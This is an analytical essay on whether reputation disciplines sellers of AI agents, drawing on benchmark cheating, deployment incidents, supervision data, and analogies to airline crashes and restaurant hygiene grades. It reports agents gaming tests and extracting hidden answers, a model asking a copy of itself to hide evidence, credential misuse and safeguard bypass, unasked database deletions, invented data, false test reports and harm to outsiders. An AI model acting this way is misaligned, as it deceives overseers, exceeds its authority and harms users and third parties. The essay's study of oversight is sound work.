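To compare visible and hidden qualities, researchers must be able to measure success. But agents sometimes get the right result by the wrong method, which makes even accuracy hard to interpret.

Rabanser and colleagues found this problem when they audited their own test of agents on GAIA. The folder each agent could open contained a file with the correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted the questions and answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites. Without the audit, they would have credited agents with solving questions whose answers the agents had looked up.

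The effect was much larger when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

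| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the estimates a robust measure of what Sol can do. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

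A customer who looks only at the finished work will tend to use the most generous of these scoring rules without knowing it. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program and accepts the repair if the program passes 50 automatic tests. An agent could pass them all by writing the 50 expected answers into the program, which would then fail on inputs the tests don't cover. The company would count the repair as a success until a user entered one of those inputs. Competition on success rates could reward this behaviour, though METR's evaluation does not show that it did. METR also cautions that the wording of the task and the software around the model can affect how often a model cheats.

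The result somewhat reassured METR, because Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of it, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. As in Karnofsky's comparison with drug tests in cycling, a lower rate of detected cheating could mean either less cheating or better concealment.

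One way to distinguish the two is to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. How much a monitor can learn from that reasoning is another quality hidden from ordinary customers, and it does not reliably improve with new models. In OpenAI's tests, monitors could infer less on average from the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking than from the older GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI examined some of the cases and attributed part of the decline to how it had graded them. In tests of whether an agent deliberately acts against its instructions or its users' interests, however, monitoring had improved and was nearly perfect.

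### Staying within the task

The evidence on OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is also mixed. OpenAI says Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the figures behind this claim. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. If both models faced the same number of tasks, that is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

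A user could easily miss some of the flagged actions. In one case, Astra used a credential it had found to read messages on Slack, an office chat service. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. In both cases, the user could still have received exactly the result they had asked for. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

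According to Socket, Astra also attempted supply chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on.

A model can behave better on average and still do more harm if it behaves worse in a particular situation. Suppose a new model commits seven fewer ordinary flagged actions per 10,000 tasks than the old one, about the difference between Astra and Sol in the simulation. Suppose also, with invented figures, that one task in 10,000 offers an opportunity to attack outsiders, which the new model takes 30% of the time and the old one 10%. Replacing the old model would then prevent seven ordinary flagged actions and add 0.2 attacks per 10,000 tasks. Total harm would rise if an attack did more than 35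 times as much damage as an ordinary flagged action, and most of the damage from attacks would fall on people who had not chosen either model.

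## Incidents and usage data from deployed agents

Tests can estimate how often an agent fails, but they show little about how customers and sellers react when an agent does real damage. Incidents show who noticed the damage and how soon, who bore the loss, what the supplier changed, and whether customers left. Usage records show how closely people supervise agents when nothing seems wrong.

### Data losses that customers noticed

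The table compares three cases in which a customer lost data. In the Swedish case, the parties dispute whether an AI agent was involved.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Swedish television edit, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disappeared | A live database, recovered later | A live database and its backups, recovered later | The finished edit of a season, but not the raw footage |
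| Who noticed | The user, within about a day | The founder, within ten minutes | The production company |
| Who bore the loss | The user | PocketOS, car rental firms and people renting cars | The production company and the broadcaster |
| What a supplier changed | Separated test databases from live ones | Delayed all deletions by 48 hours | Nothing known, since nobody has named a supplier |
| Whether the customer left | No | Kept using AI, though not necessarily the same suppliers | Not known |

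Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from descriptions in plain English. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application that held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

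Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up faults with invented data and given false reports about its tests. A less attentive user could have missed those failures, which were harder to notice than an empty database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund, and said within days that Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin praised the changes and kept using the product. The optimistic view of agents predicts roughly this outcome: a customer with a large audience complains, and the seller acts before the customer leaves. A low number of cancellations after an incident therefore does not prove that the threat of cancellation is weak, because a seller who takes the threat seriously will try to act before customers cancel.

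### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It used Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its database with another company, Railway. On 24 April 2026, the agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and, as far as PocketOS could see, the backups too.

Accounts differ on why the agent deleted the database. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login problem stopped it.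 It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent had no instruction to delete anything. Clearer instructions might have prevented a misunderstanding, but they are less likely to prevent a step the user never imagined.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the safety rules it had broken. The reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is good evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions. But it doesn't reliably show why the agent broke them, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is true.

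Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because some were published early. Crane published his on Saturday 25 April, when the latest usable backup was three months old and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything newer. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* therefore reported a partial backup with large gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data. The next day, Crane announced that the data was back, according to ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's statement that the customer has all its data back is therefore a more reliable account of the final loss than the early reports.

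Railway's recovery of the data reflects better on the company than the time it took to respond. Crane says that he alerted its chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and that more than 30 hours later he still had no answer about recovery. Both men later said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. By then, Crane's post was spreading widely, and it eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. The publicity may have sped up the response, although Crane himself said that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out. A customer without a large audience might have waited longer.

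Meanwhile, on Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. The firms had chosen PocketOS but not Cursor or Claude, and the drivers had chosen none of the three. Even this well-known case of harm to a customer therefore included a good deal of external harm.

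### Who fixed the problem

After the incident, the database host, Railway, extended its 48-hour undo period to backups and to the programming interface that the agent had used. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had this period, but the interface had deleted volumes at once. The change protects Railway's customers against accidental deletions by people as well as agents. It does not make Claude or Cursor less likely to delete a database, so customers of other hosts gain no protection from it.

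Klein and Leffler's reputation model assumes that buyers know which firm failed them, but three firms supplied parts of this system. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for its design, and put off the question of whether Anthropic was also responsible. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a key that gave it full access. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating a key didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. A reader who wants to punish the firm at fault would first have to settle this technical dispute.

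Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day, but he was speaking of AI in general, so this doesn't show whether he kept using Cursor or Railway. On Railway's forum, a customer called sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would change its system, and one participant had already added an extra kind of backup. The thread can't show how many customers left Railway, because those who did would have had little reason to join the discussion.

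Crane's post also lists earlier reports of destructive behaviour by Cursor's agent, including one from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Such reports do not establish a failure rate because they do not include the number of sessions without incident.

### The lost television season

Citing anonymous sources, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The sources put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

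TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reported that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent was responsible. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* still treats the agent's role as disputed. Both explanations could be partly right, for example if an employee gave an agent too much access, but nobody has confirmed this. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

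The case is therefore weak evidence about agents, but it shows how hard attribution can be even when the loss is obvious. If an agent did delete the season, its seller's reputation has so far escaped damage because nobody has named the seller, and if no agent was involved, the headlines have wrongly harmed the reputation of agents in general. The failure of Mastiff's backup is less disputed, and a working backup would have saved the season in either case.

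### Harm to outsiders

Crane took ten minutes to discover his loss and complain about it, but outsiders can wait much longer to learn what has happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Evaluations are tests of a model, so no customer had asked for the work that caused the harm or could become dissatisfied with it. Anthropic published further cases in October. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks, according to Observator News. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил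 смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website. An official who receives a false tip or application cannot easily tell that an AI model wrote it, so these failures could be silent and external.

In all of these cases, the developer's own disclosure was an important source of what the public knows. This changes the incentive in the reputation models, where the chance of discovery depends on customers. When the evidence is in the developer's records, the developer partly controls that chance by deciding how hard to look for problems and what to publish. A developer that cared only about this year's profit might prefer not to look. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose these incidents, which is evidence against the most cynical view of them, though they may also have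 expected the facts to come out later and do more damage.

Comparing ten minutes with 12 weeks probably understates the difference between the two kinds of harm, because the comparison includes only cases that somebody eventually discovered, and harm to outsiders is more likely to stay undiscovered.

### What the suppliers' responses reveal

Replit and Railway acted within days of a customer's public complaint, as the reputation models predict for a visible failure. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain with those models. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and customers could not see those results. If developers worked only on faults that customers notice,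 OpenAI would have had no reason to give up a month or more of sales over this one.

But OpenAI made the decision when it was already under scrutiny. It had told the Australian government about the Medicare files earlier in September, and Axios reported the same month that US senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company. After such events, a developer can expect the next failure to bring regulatory action, lawsuits and bad press as well as a few cancellations. In terms of the reputation models, the expected loss per failure had risen, perhaps enough to make caution profitable. OpenAI's managers may also have been worried about the harm itself, and we cannot separate the two motives using one decision by a company under investigation. A better test would be a case where a developer withheld a product because of private test results, without having had a recent embarrassing incident.

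Sales figures also don't show whether incidents drive customers away. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September 2026, after a report in The Business Times had put it above $40 billion in mid-August. The two reports may not have measured the same thing, but neither suggests that customers left in large numbers. Yet agents also became more capable over this period. If new abilities bring a seller 60 customers for every 100 it had, and an incident drives away 20, its customer base still grows by 40%. Someone who saw only that growth would wrongly conclude that the incident had driven no one away. Revenue is an even poorer measure of reactions to external harm, since few of the victims are customers.

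### What incident collections leave out

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but the number of reports is a poor measure of reliability. An incident is included only if somebody notices the damage, connects it to an AI system and makes it public. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds and then writes a confession easily meets all three conditions. An invented revenue figure in a report on suppliers usually goes unnoticed. A collection could therefore contain hundreds of deletions and hardly any wrong figures, even if wrong figures did more damage in total.

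The entries also repeat errors from early reporting. The PocketOS entry on the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page mentions that Railway helped recover the data. The OECD's entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" even though it is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced the recovery. An estimate of the average cost of a deletion that relied on the OECD's entry would be too high.

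Trends in the number of entries are also hard to interpret. If people gave agents twice as many tasks this year and reported deletions rose by half, the rate of deletions per task would have fallen by a quarter, unless journalists' interest in the subject had also changed. Incident collections are more useful for learning that a kind of failure exists and what conditions made it damaging. In both the PocketOS and the Replit cases, for example, the agent had access to a live database that its task did not require it to delete.

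### How supervision changes with experience

Usage data avoid some of these problems because they include uneventful sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

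New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience, passing 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

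Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check every action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But an interruption can help only if the user sees the problem in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which are mostly problems a user can see. Users may also have too little time to step in, since a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

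The figures also compare users at different stages, which makes it hard to tell how much any one person changed. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to find the setting.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff were probably right to intervene less, at least with respect to the failures they could see.

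Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, partly because it is hard to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell real ones from simulations.

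### Approving without reading

Later figures make the approvals look less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic published these figures in August to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in making human review look poor.

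An approval rate of 97% could still reflect careful review. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The rate for plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. They were evidently willing to refuse when a decision seemed worth their attention.

Focusing review on the plan is a reasonable way to save time if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. At PocketOS, the agent added the deletion on its own when it met an obstacle, so reading the task carefully beforehand would not have revealed it.

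Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

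The testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so the experiment overstates the problem to the extent that people are more careful with their own work. Testers who clicked quickly would also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so some of the decline may reflect which testers were still answering rather than a change in their behaviour. Still, most testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous. A company that counts a person's approval as a safeguard should want evidence that its own staff do much better.

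### Automation complacency

People who supervise a reliable automatic system may check it less than its remaining failures warrant, which researchers call automation complacency. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces this finding to Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which documented that operators monitored and verified a system less as its failure rate dropped. People also get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it.

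For AI agents, this would give competition over visible errors an unwanted side effect. Suppose an agent makes several obvious mistakes a day. Its user reads the work carefully and keeps the agent away from the live database. The seller then removes most of those mistakes, so the user reads less and grants wider access. The rare severe errors that remain now meet less checking and can do more damage. The expected damage per task is

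*λ*(1 − *c*)*D*,

where *λ* is the rate of severe errors, *c* is the chance that the user catches one in time, and *D* is the damage if nobody does. Work on visible errors may reduce *λ* if the two kinds of error have a common cause, but it may also reduce *c* and increase *D*.

Anthropic's tester figures suggest that *c* is not the main concern. If the chance of catching a dangerous command falls from 17% to 5%, the share that gets through rises from 83% to 95%, which increases the expected damage by only 14%. Wider permissions can matter far more. Suppose an error costs $500 when the agent works on a test copy and $100,000 when it works on the live database. Each error then costs 200 times as much on the live database, so moving the agent there would double the expected damage even if severe errors became 100 times rarer.

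Checking less can also be a sensible choice. In the earlier example of an agent that destroys $100,000 of data once in 100,000 tasks, the expected loss is $1 a task. A check that catches 13.6% of such errors saves less than 14 cents a task, which covers about seven seconds of reading by a programmer who costs $72 an hour. Checking less becomes complacency when people decide how much to check based on the errors they have seen, since those may have become much rarer while severe errors have not.

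### Whether reviewers have become complacent

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of public software projects, comes closer to following the same people over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents during seven months of 2025. Each review concerned a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it becomes part of a project. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviewers' histories.

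| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for code by human authors fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues also found no sign that the agents' proposals had become smaller, and the rise in approvals was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. They conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than a justified increase in trust, partly because reviewers who approved more also commented less.

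That last argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to criticise. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read it as carefully as before. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that better code could explain the rise in approvals. They also found that reviews arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which could reflect a longer queue, more careful reading or neither.

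In a controlled experiment, researchers know which code is faulty. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

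In interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, one described checking a system at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was doing a good job. Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. If visible errors prompt people to check, as these accounts suggest, a seller who removes those errors also removes a reason to check. But 12 people's memories of their own inattention cannot establish how common this is or how much harm it does.

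The data so far are consistent with automation complacency but don't show that it happens with agents. Experienced users supervise agents differently, and the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. But none of the studies shows that people checked less or granted wider permissions because they saw fewer errors, or that the remaining errors did more damage as a result. Researchers could test whether seeing fewer errors changes checking and permissions by randomly assigning users to two agents that differ only in how many obvious mistakes they make. After a few weeks, they would present both groups with the same request for wider access, then plant the same harmless imitation of a severe error.

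## Evidence from other products with hidden or rare defects

AI agents are too new for anyone to know how customers treat sellers after many disasters, or whether published grades reduce harm. Airlines, restaurants and oil refineries have much longer records. None is a close match for an AI agent, but each has one feature that matters for agents and that researchers have studied in detail.

### How the market punishes an airline after a crash

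If reputation can discipline sellers over any rare, severe failure, it should do so after an airline crash. The crash is on the news within hours, the public learns which airline was involved, and US government investigators publish a finding on the cause. Many passengers can book with another airline next time.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand for airlines after accidents with the demand expected without the accidents. They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the total social cost of the accident.

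*Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage) reports that airlines lost an average of $4.5 million in stock market value after a crash. Suppose a crash kills 100 people and preventing each death is worth $1 million, a low value even for the 1980s. The deaths alone then cost $100 million, and the airline's shareholders lose 4.5% of that amount. This is close to the 4% in the earlier invented example in which one customer leaves after a severe agent failure, and far below the scandal that costs the seller 40 times the harm.

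The demand figures suggest a larger loss to airlines than the fall in share value does. Moses and Savage put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. Share value may have fallen by less because investors expected the airline to save some costs or win back some of the business. Alternatively, the estimate of lost demand may be too high, since Borenstein and Zimmerman consider the evidence for it weak. Insurance also covers most of the direct costs of an accident, so the fall in share value leaves out much of what victims' families receive.

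Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared crashes caused by pilot error with crashes in which the airline was not at fault. Airlines' share prices fell after pilot-error crashes but did not change significantly after the others. Investors evidently responded to what a crash revealed about the airline, not just to the bad publicity.

Aircraft manufacturers can lose more than airlines after a crash. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimates that a manufacturer loses $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raises doubts about the aircraft's structure. Chalk attributes part of this loss to the market rather than to lawsuits or regulators. The figure isn't directly comparable with the airlines' $4.5 million, which averages over many kinds of accident. But a larger loss would make sense, because a structural defect may be present in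 every aircraft of the same model, while a tired pilot is a problem for only one airline. A fault in an AI model is more like the structural defect, because all customers use copies of the same model.

Not everyone accepts that a falling share price makes airlines safer. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large price movements after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. If they are right, the fall gives managers no direct reason to spend more on safety. Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, but airlines rarely compete on it openly.

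Flying became very safe anyway, but reputation doesn't fully explain why. Deregulation ended government control of fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to exist, as the Cato Institute points out, and it sets safety rules for every airline. Pilots are also on the plane, so they have a strong personal reason to refuse a dangerous flight.

The airline studies are most relevant to AI agent failures that are public and clearly the seller's fault. Even then, the seller's loss may be a small fraction of the harm. No public investigator determines who was at fault when an agent fails, which left the blame for the PocketOS deletion in dispute. If investors react to a crash only when the airline is at fault, the seller of an agent may lose very little when nobody can establish fault.

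### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

A government can measure a hidden quality and publish the result, as Los Angeles County did with the cleanliness of restaurant kitchens. This can warn buyers before they are harmed, whereas publicity after a disaster comes too late for the victims.

In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers seldom saw the results. Within a month, the county passed a rule requiring restaurants to display a grade card in the window, although cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory. Inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

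*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses inspection records and confidential tax data to study 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary, though restaurants in the voluntary group may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

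Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, and Jin and Leslie found signs of both. Scores bunched at exactly 90, which suggests that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. But violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%. Inspectors would find those harder to ignore because a colleague might notice them at the next visit.

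In the best-known result, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory restaurant hygiene grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Other governments cited this figure when debating whether to introduce grades.

### The dispute over food poisoning

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected many more years of data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and concluded that the evidence does not support the health result. They did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. Their main objection is that Southern California had just been through a large salmonella outbreak, which public health researchers traced mainly to contaminated eggs from one ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years as egg producers adopted vaccination and testing.

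Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they covered the outbreak's decline but not its peak. Their study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and the outbreak had little effect on the north. Food poisoning would therefore have fallen faster in Los Angeles than in the rest of the state even without the grades. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

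The other objection concerns the calculation. Jin and Leslie also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a comparison, to remove any general change in hospital admissions. Their method let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend for both elsewhere. Ho and colleagues show the effect of this assumption by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. On a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%, food poisoning changed by −0.19 in both places. Other digestive illnesses changed by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect of the grades should then be

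(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

or practically nothing. The original method replaces both trends outside Los Angeles with their average, −0.05, and its fitted values for Los Angeles are −0.20 and 0.09. The result is

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29,

which looks like a fall of about a quarter.

The table converts Ho and colleagues' estimates for 1995 to 1999 into percentages. The first row is their replication of the original result using slightly different data.

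| Method | Area treated as having compulsory grades | Comparison area | Estimated change in food poisoning admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −27% |
| Original | Rest of Southern California, where grading did not change | Rest of California, including Los Angeles | −24% |
| Corrected | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −18% |
| Corrected, with another common infection included | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −10% (not significant) |
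| Corrected | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | 0% (not significant) |

The second row is a placebo test. The original method finds a large benefit from grades even in counties that made no change, so it must be measuring something other than the effect of grades. The third row shows that correcting the calculation alone does not remove the effect. The dispute is therefore mostly about which places are a fair comparison for Los Angeles.

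Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, accept that the fall in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but say it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that such an effect should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. In the model, however, the effect is equally large across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is a better explanation than the grades, since the decline had also begun years before anyone proposed them.

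The grades may still have affected health. The zero in the last row has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −18% to +22%, which is consistent with a useful reduction of 10%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 of these admissions a year. Food poisoning comes in outbreaks, which makes a real fall in admissions harder to distinguish from chance. Ho and colleagues mention a single outbreak at the poultry company Foster Farms that put about 190 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of the state's usual annual total. If cases were independent, chance would rarely move an expected count of 360 by more than about 40, so a fall of 72, or 20%, would stand out. Like cases of food poisoning, an agent's failures can arrive together, as in the earlier example of the website that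 changes its format. A certificate for agents might therefore raise test scores within a year while its effect on rare disasters remained unknown for much longer.

### How inspectors and sellers respond to a grade

A published grade also gives sellers a reason to influence the grader. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) examined 140,163 restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County from 2014 to 2016. Most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for eleven the inspector deducts two or four points, depending on severity. If a restaurant has already lost eight points, a two-point deduction leaves it with 90 and an A, while a four-point deduction leaves it with 88 and a B.

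Inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when it could raise the grade, even compared with inspections of slightly cleaner restaurants. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have manipulated as many as 5,921 scores, which is only 4% of all inspections but 27% of those in which the choice could affect the grade. Publishing the score itself would weaken the incentive, because a restaurant would gain no more from moving from 89 to 90 than from 90 to 91. A certificate for agents that shows only "pass" or "fail" creates the same incentive, especially if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

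The effect of disclosure also depends on where and how prominently the information appears. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco, found that posting the scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning for the restaurants with the worst scores reduced intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received one warning were less likely to receive a second.

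Restaurants had some reason to keep clean even without grades. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that chain membership encouraged good hygiene and that repeat customers affected the strength of the incentive, though grade cards still brought a significant improvement. Franchised restaurants, which independent owners run under a chain's name, tended to free-ride on its reputation. A small company that builds a careless agent on a famous developer's model is in a similar position, since customers may trust the product because of the developer's name.

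The restaurant evidence supports certification for qualities that an inspector can check directly, such as a refrigerator's temperature or an agent's inability to reach a company's backups. But Los Angeles inspected each restaurant only about twice a year, which is too seldom for an agent whose model changes every few months. Diners also protect themselves by choosing a clean restaurant, whereas the buyer of an agent gains nothing from a certificate that protects only other people.

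### Personal injuries and explosions at Texas City

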